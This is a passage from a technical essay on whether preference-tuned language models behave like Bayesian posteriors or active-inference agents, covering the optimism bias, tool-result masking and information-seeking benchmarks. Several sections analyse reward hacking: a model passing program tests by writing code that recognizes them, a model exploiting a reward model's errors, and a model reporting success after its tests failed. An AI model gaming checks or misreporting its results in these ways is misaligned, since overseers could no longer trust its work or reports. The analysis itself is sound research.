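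According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, while developers train a new generation of a model perhaps once a year. They say developers could tighten the loop by training new models on published output from old ones, tuning models on their conversations with users, or having a model learn continuously from its users' responses. They expect tighter loops to make models more aware of themselves and more like agents, including by learning to change the world to match their predictions.

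Their paper uses "active inference" in a broader sense than the one that produces G. Its argument rests on reducing prediction error, with no preference prior or credit for information. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan asks how the theory accounts for preferences. Kulveit answers that an agent driven only to reduce prediction error would mostly try to make its surroundings predictable, but that living things also have what the literature calls fixed priors. For example, an animal keeps expecting a normal body temperature however cold it gets, so it can satisfy the expectation only by warming up. Tuning might give a language model something similar by making it expect to write text that people like.

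Kulveit also describes action as conditioning. To pick up a cup, the brain works out the most likely muscle positions, given that the hand will soon be holding the cup. Control as inference works the same way, so the fact that tuning conditions a model on a good outcome does not favour either theory.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues see a deeper difference between these systems and living things. Both have generative models, but an organism has to predict and control how its own actions will affect what it senses. It can therefore intervene in the world and constantly test its model, which a model that learns passively from text never does. Pezzulo and colleagues consider such intervention and testing essential to genuine understanding.

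Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is mostly a matter of degree, and that the distinction may largely disappear as feedback gets faster. Part of the disagreement is about which feedback loop to look at. A model that searches the web or runs a program reads the result within seconds and can change its next step, which they accept as a minimal version of the loop. But its weights stay the same, so what it learns doesn't last beyond the conversation. The objection from Pezzulo and colleagues is strongest for the original model, which learned everything from other people's records. It is weaker for a model tuned on tasks in which it acts and gets the result back, because that tuning depends on the effects of its own actions.

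Kulveit and colleagues point out that a deployed language model does not distinguish its output from its input. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. They compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggest that marking the model's own words might reduce its false statements.

### How close training comes to the posterior

The proof that q* is the optimum requires a model flexible enough to represent q*, a penalty measured against the original model, and training that continues until the objective stops improving. Developers can instead drop the penalty and stop training once the model reaches a chosen KL divergence from the original.

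In an ideal case, stopping early gives exactly the same answer. Suppose every update changes the log-probability of each reply in proportion to how far its reward is above the current average. After a total amount of training t, the model is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( t r(x) )

which is the posterior with β = 1/t. A method known as natural gradient ascent works this way if the model can adjust each reply separately. Ordinary gradient ascent does not, because it also multiplies each change by the reply's current probability, so rare replies change slowly.

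The complaint example shows this effect when each of the three replies has its own adjustable score. If we stop ordinary gradient ascent at the same KL distance as the posterior for β = 1 (0.35 nats), the model is helpful 55% of the time, vague 38% and rude 7%. The posterior is helpful 50% of the time, vague 46% and rude 4%. The average rewards are nearly the same, −0.60 for the model that stopped early and −0.57 for the posterior, but the model that stopped early is rude about twice as often.

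*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao and colleagues, which Hubinger and colleagues cite, found that an explicit KL penalty earned more reward from the reward model than early stopping did at the same KL distance, but no more true reward. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues holds for early stopping, but they think the choice between the two methods may matter little in practice, as long as something limits the divergence. However, the extra predicted reward shows that the two methods produce different policies, and average true reward is a poor guide to how often a model does something rare and bad.

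Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance during tuning. Korbak and colleagues mention this regularity, but their account does not yet explain it. The posterior q* follows the same pattern if the rewards of the original model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its expected reward is then higher by σ²/β and the KL distance is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). However, almost any smooth path away from the original model begins this way, with a different slope, so the pattern is only weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

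Some training methods limit how far the model moves in each step, but not how far it ends up from the original model. Hubinger and colleagues mention a term of this kind in proximal policy optimization, a standard tuning algorithm. If each round of training finds the best update relative to the previous round, the result after n rounds is p(x) exp( n r(x)/β ) / Z, the posterior with β divided by n. The strength of the condition therefore depends on the total amount of training. In the complaint example, ten rounds with β = 1 would make the model helpful 99.99% of the time.

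Another departure from the posterior is mode collapse, a tuned model's tendency to settle on one kind of high-reward reply and neglect others that are just as good. In the posterior, two replies with the same reward keep their original ratio, so if one was three times as common as the other before tuning, it still is afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, because tuning penalizes a model for saying things people would not approve of, but not for leaving out things they would. Both directions have the same optimum, so this explanation applies only when training falls short of it. Hubinger and colleagues also regard mode collapse as a sign that tuned models may depart from the posterior in other ways, although they add that a narrower range of outputs might make a model safer.

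Reinforcement learning on long tasks moves further from these assumptions. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets a reward of 0 if the tests pass and a negative reward if they fail. The original model repairs the fault 9% of the time, passes by cheating 1% of the time (it writes code that recognizes the tests), and otherwise fails. As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches the original model conditioned on success, which makes a real repair 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. If β is exactly zero, every mixture of repairing and cheating is optimal, including cheating every time. The original model then affects only which mixture training finds.

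A developer also has a strong reason to weaken the penalty on hard tasks. If the original model succeeds one time in a million, the tuned model will succeed half the time only if the reward for success exceeds the reward for failure by about 13.8β, since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. The formula for q* would still keep the different ways of succeeding in their original proportions. But training can only reinforce successes it samples, and when these are so rare, the first method to work gets a head start unrelated to the original model's preferences.

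## Does the optimism bias appear in language models?

Researchers have measured the optimism bias in the decision transformer, which is the same kind of neural network as a language model but learns from records of games or robot movements instead of text. It learns to predict each action in a record from what came before and from the return, the total reward earned over the rest of the record. When a user asks for a high return, it chooses the actions that tended to precede such returns in the records.

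### Asking for a return that came from luck

In 2022, three groups showed that this method can fail in random environments however much data the model has. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game with three actions, one that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records come from a player who chose at random, two-thirds of the games that returned 1 show the safe action and one-third show this gamble. A model trained on these records and conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average.

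They also tested Connect Four against an opponent that ignores the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of imitating records, and ESPER is the fix they propose.

| | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
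| Decision transformer | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the decision transformer reached at most 0.2 in that game. On 2048, the decision transformer did no better with all five million frames than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve the outcome it is conditioned on only if knowing that outcome would not help predict how the world responds to each action. A return does not meet this condition, since knowing that a gambler earned 1 reveals that the gamble paid off. ESPER therefore sorts the records into clusters that reveal as little as possible about the world's random responses. It trains one network to predict the next state from the cluster, and adjusts the clusters to make that prediction worse.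 It then labels every record with its cluster's average return, so a lucky gamble gets the same low label as an unlucky one.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A model conditioned on a return of 100 takes the gamble and gets 1 on average. The paper's method instead conditions on a learned summary of the future. Given the history and the current action, the summary must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state, so it can describe the agent's later actions but not its luck. To act, the method samples many summaries and uses the one with the highest estimated return. On a slippery grid, it did about as well as a decision transformer when the data came from a fairly competent player, and its advantage grew as the player became more random.

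Like Levine's fixed dynamics, both repairs keep the agent from conditioning on lucky outcomes, but they do so by changing what the model is conditioned on, and the training objective is still ordinary imitation.

How random does an environment have to be before this matters? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a limit on the gap between the return a model asks for and the return it gets:

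gap ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of records that reached the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If nothing is random, the gap is zero. The gap can be larger when the requested return is rarer, because rare returns are more likely to result from luck. With five steps, a 1% chance of departure and a return that one record in ten reached, the limit on the gap is 3 out of a possible 5, which is a weak guarantee for a nearly deterministic task.

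Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran decision transformers on standard robot benchmarks, where older methods usually did better. Those benchmarks have no random dynamics, so the weaker results have other causes, such as the model's inability to combine the good parts of different recorded runs.

### When conditioning on success is safe

In one example, a player chooses between a good action that succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one that succeeds 10% of the time, and the recorded player chose the bad one 90% of the time. A model conditioned on success picks each action half the time, and requesting a different return doesn't fix this. Yang and colleagues tested the same problem with 1,000 samples, and their method came close to always choosing the good action.

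The conditioned model's 50% success rate is well below the possible 90% but well above the recorded player's 18%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that exact conditioning on a pass/fail outcome never lowers the success rate. In a one-step problem, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, both weighted by how often the player chose each action. Here the ratio is 1.78, which matches the 178% increase from 18% to 50%.

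The paper traces the harm to a success criterion that differs from what one actually wants, such as the common one of counting a record as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. In its example, one option among 100 has an average reward of 0.9 and usually stays close to it. The other 99 average 0.5 and often land near 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical other option 30%, so imitating the successes helps. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical other option 6.4%, so imitation favours the volatile options.

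Developers of language models do something similar when they sample many replies, keep the ones with high rewards and tune the model to imitate them. This can select for lucky replies only if chance affects the reward after the model has replied.

### Text that the model did not write

The optimism bias does not arise within a single reply, because the model chooses every token and luck plays no part. Karwowski and Douglas study a different fault, incoherence, which is closer to pessimism and can appear even without randomness. In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one of the next two trails leads to the finish and the other to a chasm. In the forest, both trails lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The original model picks trails at random, so the ridge succeeds half the time, and the conditioned model takes the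 ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%. But once on the ridge, the conditioned model would always choose the right trail, so it undervalues its own later choices. Retraining the model on its own actions reduces the fault.

In conversations and tool use, the transcript also contains text the model did not write, such as the user's replies, search results and error messages. This text comes from the environment's dynamics, which can be random. If a developer keeps only the transcripts labelled "good" and trains the model to predict all the text in them, the model learns how users and tools behave when things go well.

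Most developers of agents avoid this by masking, which means leaving some tokens out of the training loss. Write θ for the model's weights. The log-probability that the model gives to a transcript is

Σₜ ln p_θ(aₜ | past) + Σₜ ln p_θ(oₜ | past)

where the first sum covers the model's own text and the second covers everything else. Changing the weights changes what the model writes but not how a real search engine responds to a given query. The gradient of expected reward therefore contains only the first sum:

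∇ E[R] = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ ln p_θ(aₜ | past) ]

If the developer also trains on the log-probabilities of the results, weighted by reward, the model learns to give more probability to results that came with high rewards. This conditions its predictions about the world on success. Masking the results out of the training loss prevents this.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to tuning by reinforcement learning, gives a simple rule: the loss should include the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not tool results or retrieved passages. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the rows that the database returns, both because the model would otherwise memorize the contents of particular databases and because tokens it never chose would distort its training. The rows stay in the model's input, so it can still use them. Neither reason concerns optimism,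 but masking plays the same role as Levine's fixed dynamics.

### What masking does not fix

Masking the world's responses during training solves only half of the problem. A decision transformer learns to predict only actions, yet it still gambles because the bias in its choices comes from the labels.

In the earlier search example, a model can answer from memory for a reward of −1, or search for a reward of 0 if the search works and −4 if it fails. Searches work half the time, and the original model searches half the time. The table compares four ways to tune this model, assuming that masking doesn't change its predictions of the tool's results.

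| Training | How often the model searches | Forecast that a search works |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate whole transcripts, each kept with probability exp(r) | 58% | 98% |
| The same, with tool results masked | 58% | 50% |
| Imitate whole transcripts, each kept with probability 1 + r/4 | 40% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, results masked | 27% | 50% |

Searching has an average reward of −2, so the model should search less than it did before. Masking the search results corrects the model's forecast but not its choice. Keeping transcripts with a probability linear in reward moves the choice in the right direction but leaves the forecast wrong, as it did for the courier. Reinforcement learning with a live tool and masked results corrects both, because failed searches stay in the data and lower the average reward for searching.

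Repetition makes the first two methods worse. If the developer retrains the model on its own successes ten times, keeping each transcript with probability exp(r), the model ends up searching 96% of the time.

### How tuning changes a model's predictions of the world

In practice, masking does change a model's forecasts. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained two small language models on 50,000 transcripts of another model working at a computer terminal. The terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model to predict only the commands and reasoning, with the terminal's output masked, and another to predict the output as well.

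The version with masked output became worse than the original model at predicting the terminal. Early in training, the updates that improved the model's actions also improved its predictions. Within 20 steps, the updates that improved actions had become unrelated to those that improved predictions, and training on actions alone no longer maintained the model's ability to predict the terminal.

The two versions solved about the same number of new tasks at first, but they differed after Zhang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to both. For the smaller model, training on the output raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 5.6% to 7.2%. For the larger model, it lowered that share from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

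This is evidence that masking has a drawback, but not that either version is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability the models assigned to the output that actually appeared. That score gets worse if a model predicts too many successes, too many failures, or merely becomes worse at predicting what error messages look like. Detecting optimism would require comparing the predicted success rate with the real one.

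Training a model to predict the world's responses also does not bias it, provided that the transcripts are a fair sample of what happens. The model becomes optimistic if the developer first discards the failed attempts, which is tempting when the same transcripts have to teach it good actions.

The form of the loss can also produce favourable forecasts. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict the next observation, but replaces the usual loss of −ln p with 1 − p, so that unpredictable fragments of output matter less. It also drops tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold. With the usual loss, the best forecast for a tool that works 60% of the time is 60%. With 1 − p, raising the forecast lowers the expected loss whenever success is the more common result, so by itself this loss would push the forecast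 up to the threshold. For a tool that usually fails, it makes the model too pessimistic. The loss exaggerates whatever is most common, and this effect does not come from conditioning on success.

### Telling the bias from its lookalikes

Other signs of optimism in language models need similar care. Suppose a developer uses a tuned model to simulate a user, and the simulated user is easier to please than real ones. The model may have learned from conversations that ended well, which would be the optimism bias. Or the politeness trained into its own replies may have spread to the replies it writes for others. The first explanation is more likely if the effect disappears when the developer masks the user's turns, and the second is more likely if the effect remains.

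We should compare a tuned model's forecasts of tool results with the original model's, because people who write about software may report what worked more often than what failed, and a model could learn that imbalance from ordinary text before anyone tunes it. The optimism bias should add to the imbalance, and should grow as the developer keeps a smaller and luckier share of the transcripts.

The likely explanation for an overestimate of task success depends on when the model makes it. A forecast made before the model calls a tool can be too high because it assumes good luck. If the model has already seen its tests fail and still reports success, assumed luck can't explain the report, and a reward for confident reports is a more natural explanation. If the model has not run the tests, whether its program works is a hidden state, and conditioning on success also inflates beliefs about hidden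 states, as it did for the courier with the smudged label.

### Selecting the errors in a reward

A tuned model can also disappoint when nothing in the world is random, because the reward is wrong. Suppose the score that a reward model gives to a reply is the reply's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow the same zero-mean distribution, then by symmetry each accounts, on average, for half of any given score, so a reply that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

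Equal variance guarantees this result when both quantities follow bell curves, but not in general. Suppose quality is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error follows a bell curve with the same variance. A reply that scores 3 then almost certainly has a quality of 1, so two-thirds of its score is error.

Conditioning on the score, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, selects for both quality and error. If each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, tuning with β = 1 raises the average score by 2 and the average quality by 1, at a divergence of 1 nat from the original model. With a perfect reward, the same divergence would have raised quality by 1.41. The ratio of the two quality gains, 0.71, is the correlation between score and quality. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* derives a similar factor for pass/fail criteria. The benefit of a flawed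 criterion is the correlation between its ranking of the actions and the true ranking, multiplied by a term for how sharply it separates them. A flawed criterion can therefore improve the model more than an accurate one that barely distinguishes the actions, but if the correlation is negative, the model gets worse.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that all replies are equally good but the reward model overrates one in a thousand by 10 points. With β = 1, the weight of those replies is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they make up 96% of what the tuned model writes. The same arithmetic applied to the courier's gate, where one unlikely good outcome outweighed everything else. Unlike the courier, who could not make the gate open, the model can write the overrated reply every time.

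Masking and fixed dynamics therefore do not protect against errors in the reward. Rerunning a model exposes reliance on luck, because the model then earns less reward than expected. But a model that exploits a fixed error earns the high score on every run, and only a judge that does not share the error can expose it.

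## Do preference-tuned language models seek information?

A language model that asks a useful question fits both theories, as long as it plans beyond its next message. In the Cambridge example, control as inference already gives such a model a reason to ask which office the user means, and active inference only adds a credit for the information. We therefore learn little about a model's objective by counting its useful questions. The theories disagree about questions whose answers cannot change anything the model does. (Kulveit and colleagues' broader version of active inference makes no prediction about such questions, because it has no credit for information.)

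### Asking for the user's birth month

Suppose the original model asks users for their month of birth in 1% of conversations, because people sometimes do. The month has no bearing on the sales figures, and the extra message lowers the reward by 0.5. KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1 cuts the rate to 0.6%. Active inference with the same preferences and the original model as the policy prior raises it to 6.8%, because the reply provides ln 12 nats of information, which multiplies the odds of asking by 12. If the user has already mentioned the month, the reply provides no information and both theories predict 0.6%.

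A higher rate of asking would not be enough to show that a model has an epistemic term, because raters may enjoy small talk, and ordinary reward would then raise the rate too. But an epistemic term, which gives credit for information, should make the odds of asking grow with the number of possible answers, even when none of them is useful. Going from two equally likely answers to 12 should multiply the odds by six, beyond any change in the original model's odds of asking.

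A simpler test would let the model ask one question, about either the office or the month. A planner that maximizes reward and an agent that minimizes G can choose differently here.

A model that fails to ask useful questions either does not plan for what it would learn or gets too little credit for information to make up for that.

### Buttons with unknown payouts

The cleanest tests of exploration use bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems. In the main problem, one of five buttons pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In each round, the model reads a description of the problem and its past choices, then picks the next button. Most runs last 100 rounds.

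The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. They presented the options as buttons or advertisements, included or omitted a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, and showed the raw history or each option's average. They also asked for a single choice or a probability distribution, with or without letting the model reason first.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. This resembles a greedy algorithm, which tries every button once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. The greedy algorithm fails because one unlucky try can make it abandon the best button permanently. The best button gives no reward on its first try 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the other four gives a reward is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.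 The greedy algorithm therefore abandons the best button at least 35% of the time in this problem.

GPT-4 with the hint, the averages and step-by-step reasoning was the only combination of model and prompt that explored well, and its reward was about as high as Thompson sampling's. It failed when the averages were removed from the prompt. Because the hint told the model to explore, it is also hard to attribute the success to the model's own objective.

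Some other combinations failed by choosing all the buttons about equally often. An agent that keeps doing this is more likely to be choosing at random than seeking information, because a novelty bonus would not sustain the behavior for long. The bonus is roughly 1/(2n) nats after n tries of a button, so with β = 1, the difference of 0.2 between the average rewards would outweigh it after a few tries. After 20 tries of each button, the bonus is only about 0.025 nats.

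*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploitation test, models were given a finished history of results from five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often got this wrong, especially with long histories or close averages, while GPT-5-mini was always right. The earlier failure to explore was therefore partly a failure to work out which button had the highest average. But a perfect score on this test does not show that a newer model explores, since the greedy algorithm would also get one.

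In harder versions, the best action depended on a situation described by a few numbers or a short text. The language models did worse as the problems grew. Tools and summaries of the history helped, but linear regression still did better than the models on the larger problems, even when the true relationship was not linear.

The second half of the study used the models to explore, but only by suggesting a few candidates from a very large set, such as films to recommend or titles for a research abstract. A standard bandit algorithm could then balance exploring and exploiting by deciding which candidate to try and when to stop trying it. The models' suggestions were much better than those of simple alternatives, which fits the idea that a language model is a good action prior.

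### Twenty Questions with an exact solver

Asking questions is closer to what an assistant does. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) built a version of Twenty Questions where they could calculate the model's uncertainty exactly. A program picks an item at random from a table of items and their attributes. The model asks about one attribute at a time, and the program looks up the true answer. Each answer eliminates the items that don't match. The remaining items are equally likely, so if there are m of them, the uncertainty is ln m nats.

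In a sample transcript, the hidden item is one of 25 places, so the uncertainty is 3.22 nats. The model's question is whether the place is coastal, and the answer is no, which leaves nine places and 2.20 nats. The drop of 1.02 nats was partly luck, because the question split the places 16 to 9 and so had an expected information gain of 0.65 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

To find the best possible play, Dutta and colleagues work backwards through the sets of items that could remain. If C is the current set and an attribute would divide it into smaller sets Cᵥ, one for each answer v, the smallest expected number of further questions is

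Cost(C) = min over attributes of ( 1 + Σᵥ (|Cᵥ| / |C|) × Cost(Cᵥ) )

where |C| is the number of items in C, and Cost is zero once a single item remains or no attribute can separate the rest. With four items left, a question that splits them two and two leads to an average of 2 questions in total. One that splits them three and one leads to 2.25. They call a model's average excess over the solver its planning gap.

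They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. One set of tables described places, cars and animals by yes/no attributes, with 25 or 100 items per table. Another set described 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects by eight attributes, such as colour and material, with up to five values each. The models could not use tools, and randomness in their replies was turned off.

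The models reduced their uncertainty as they went, but asked more questions than the solver. Dutta and colleagues plot average uncertainty but don't report a planning gap for any model, so it is hard to say how inefficient the models were. Some of the gap may also come from missing information rather than poor planning. The solver knows the whole table, but the prompt templates in the paper contain only the attribute names, and a model without the table would have to guess which questions divide the items evenly. In the sample transcript, the model counts exactly nine remaining places, which suggests that it had the table in some form, but the paper leaves this unclear.

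The benchmark can't show whether a model has an epistemic term, because the whole task is to identify the item and every informative question helps with that. The researchers also told the models to keep asking until one item was left, so the results measure how well a model searches when told to.

Dutta and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Let R(q) be the expected loss of the best decision an agent can make with belief q. The agent should ask a question before deciding if

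R(q) − E[ R(q after the reply) ] > λ × cost

where λ sets how much the cost of asking matters. The left side is the value of information. It equals the expected information gain if the final decision is to state a probability for every possible state and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. A credit for information is then exactly right, with no extra curiosity, because the agent's only job is to have an accurate belief. With most other losses, the two sides of the comparison come apart, as they did for the birth month.

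Other question games give similar results. *GuessingGame* (2025) lets a model ask free-form questions about a hidden object and estimates how much each one reveals. Over 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain shortened the expected game length by 43%. Prompts that forced weaker models to vary their questions raised them to GPT-4o's level. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) uses a game in which a player has a limited number of questions and shots and must choose when to ask and when to act. Llama-4-Scout won 68.8% of games against an opponent that fired at random. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average human player at both asking and answering questions.

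People also fall short of an exact solver at Twenty Questions, yet they seek information, so a language model's shortfall does not show that it fails to seek information. But the game rewards information, so a reward maximizer that plans well would also do well at it.

### Choosing the questions outside the model

A developer can get a model to ask better questions without changing the model's objective. Dutta and colleagues show this in a second experiment, where the hidden state is the style a customer wants for a product description. The tone is formal or friendly, the length short or medium, and the format bullet points or a paragraph. A controller can ask up to three fixed questions, one about each, and a simulated customer answers truthfully. The first question asked takes 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. GPT-4o then writes the description in a single call. A program checks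 that the description contains the product features word for word and has the right format and length, but it does not check the tone.

The controller, not the language model, decides whether to ask a question. It ranks the remaining questions by uncertainty per token and stops when the best score falls below a threshold. At the start, all three questions have the same uncertainty, 0.69 nats, so information alone gives no reason to ask about format before tone. Dutta and colleagues therefore weighted format at 1, length at 0.6 and tone at 0.25. They then tuned the threshold and the maximum number of questions on 24 tasks and tested the result on 24 others.

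With the tuned controller, nine of 24 descriptions (37.5%) passed the check, compared with one of 24 (4.2%) when the controller asked nothing and used a default style. The average number of tokens rose from 112 to 219.

With the tuned settings, the weights limit the controller to the two questions that affect the check. Each style choice starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the unit used in the paper. The format question scores 1/24, or 0.042, and the length question, asked second, scores 0.6/48, or 0.0125. Both are above the tuned threshold of 0.01. The tone question would score 0.25/72, or 0.003, so the controller never asks it. The researchers used the weights to supply the knowledge of which questions matter, just as a designer who uses G has to decide in advance which facts matter.

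Most of the remaining failures were not due to missing information either. The controller knew the format and length in all 24 tasks, but 15 descriptions still failed, so GPT-4o must have reworded a feature or missed the format or word count. These errors also help explain the very low score without questions. The default style has the right format and length a quarter of the time on average. If the same 37.5% of those descriptions passed, we would expect about two passes in 24, and there was one.

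BED-LLM (Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the same family. According to Dutta and colleagues, it treats clarification as Bayesian experimental design and values questions by their expected information gain. Another system, Uncertainty of Thoughts, simulates possible conversations and rewards questions for the information they would bring. In both systems, a procedure outside the language model assigns value to information. If such a procedure improved results, that would show that valuing information is useful, but it would also suggest that the model alone did not value information enough or could not calculate its value well.

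Dutta and colleagues also describe benchmarks that test the model's own behaviour. CLAMBER (2024) tests whether language models notice that a request is ambiguous and clarify it, and Ask-when-Needed studies tool use under unclear instructions. These are closer to the Cambridge problem than Twenty Questions is, because the model has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. But the questions still help with the task, so a high score would be compatible with either theory.

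### A counsellor that uses expected free energy

Developers can also use G itself to choose conversational moves. In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called PUMA, which they tested on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages: not seeing a problem, seeing it but being unsure, and preparing to act. PUMA keeps a belief about the stage and predicts how each of 17 kinds of counselling move, such as an open question or a reflection, would affect it. It picks a kind of move, and a language model then writes the reply.

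Their score for a move a is

G(a) = E_q[ H[q(s′ | o′, a)] ] − E_q[ ln p~(o′) ]

where s′ is the client's next state and o′ the client's next reply. The second part is the usual pragmatic value with a minus sign. The first is only the uncertainty that remains after the reply. The expected information gain also depends on the uncertainty before it, H[q(s′ | a)]. Luo and colleagues drop that quantity because they expect it to vary little between moves.

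Uncertainty about the client's stage before the reply may vary a lot between moves, since the system assumes that different moves change the client in different ways. Suppose one move is certain to bring the client to a known stage, while another leaves two stages equally likely and gets a reply that indicates the right one four times in five. The second move starts with 0.69 nats of uncertainty and ends with 0.50, so it provides 0.19 nats of information. If the pragmatic values are equal, the full G favours the second move by 0.19, while the simplified score favours the first by 0.50 because it rewards making the client predictable, whether or not the counsellor learns anything.

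How PUMA calculates the score is also unclear. The paper lists weights of 0.4 for the epistemic part and 0.6 for the pragmatic part. But in the printed selection prompt, the researchers simply ask a language model to name the best move after considering what it still needs to learn and what would help the client change. If that prompt makes the choice, PUMA tests an instruction to explore instead of the formula, much like the hint in the bandit experiments.

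Luo and colleagues compared PUMA with earlier counselling systems on simulated clients. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, 75.9% of clients reached the preparation stage, compared with 52% for DIIR, the best earlier system. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 59%. PUMA also needed about one turn fewer. When they removed the selection step based on G from the Qwen version, the share of clients reaching preparation fell to 62.1%.

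That drop is the evidence most relevant to an epistemic term, but it is weak. The percentages are consistent with a group of 29 clients, so the drop is probably from 22 successes to 18. Removing the model's prior belief, or keeping predictions about the client out of the selection step, gave the same 62.1% success rate. The test also removes both parts of G at once, so it can't show what the epistemic part contributes.

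The simulated clients are also built to reward exploration. Each has a list of concerns and motivations, and leaves the first stage once the counsellor has touched on 30% of them. A counsellor that planned ahead to maximize the client's progress would therefore try to discover these concerns and motivations, even with no separate reward for gaining information. Luo and colleagues use the simulator to compare systems and don't treat the results as evidence of clinical benefit. They also had another language model grade the counselling, and it gave PUMA an average of 4.37 out of 5, against 3.85 for the human reference replies. This gap is as likely to reflect the grader's biases as the quality of the counselling.

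### What different kinds of training reward

Whether a tuned model asks the Cambridge question should depend heavily on what its developers rate. Suppose the original model asks and guesses equally often. If raters score only the next message, using the log preferences from earlier, the question is worth −2.04 and the guess −1.79. If they score the finished conversation instead, and the assistant always sends the right office's figures after the reply, asking is worth −1.14, including a penalty of 0.5 for the extra message. KL-regularized reinforcement learning then gives these probabilities of asking:

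| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters score the next message | 44% | 27% |
| Raters score the whole conversation | 66% | 93% |

Stronger tuning makes the two models differ more. Neither gets any credit for information, so a developer who saw only the bottom row might mistake the model for an information seeker. The birth month question would distinguish it from one, because tuning on whole conversations makes that question rarer, from 1% to 0.1% at β = 0.25.

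Scoring single messages can encourage or discourage questions, depending on how raters judge a question without seeing what it leads to. Raters who like being consulted might score a question above a guess, and strong tuning would then produce a model that asks even when the request is clear. Either way, the rating leaves out how much the user's reply would improve the final answer, so the model's tendency to ask doesn't adjust to how ambiguous the request is.

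Scoring whole conversations also has a weakness when the original model rarely asks questions. If it asks in one of every 1,000 conversations, tuning on the full conversation raises the rate to only about 0.2% with β = 1, and to 1.3% with β = 0.25. Asking is still the better action, but the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. A tuned model that seldom asks could therefore still have an objective that favours asking, along with an action prior learned from writers who seldom asked.
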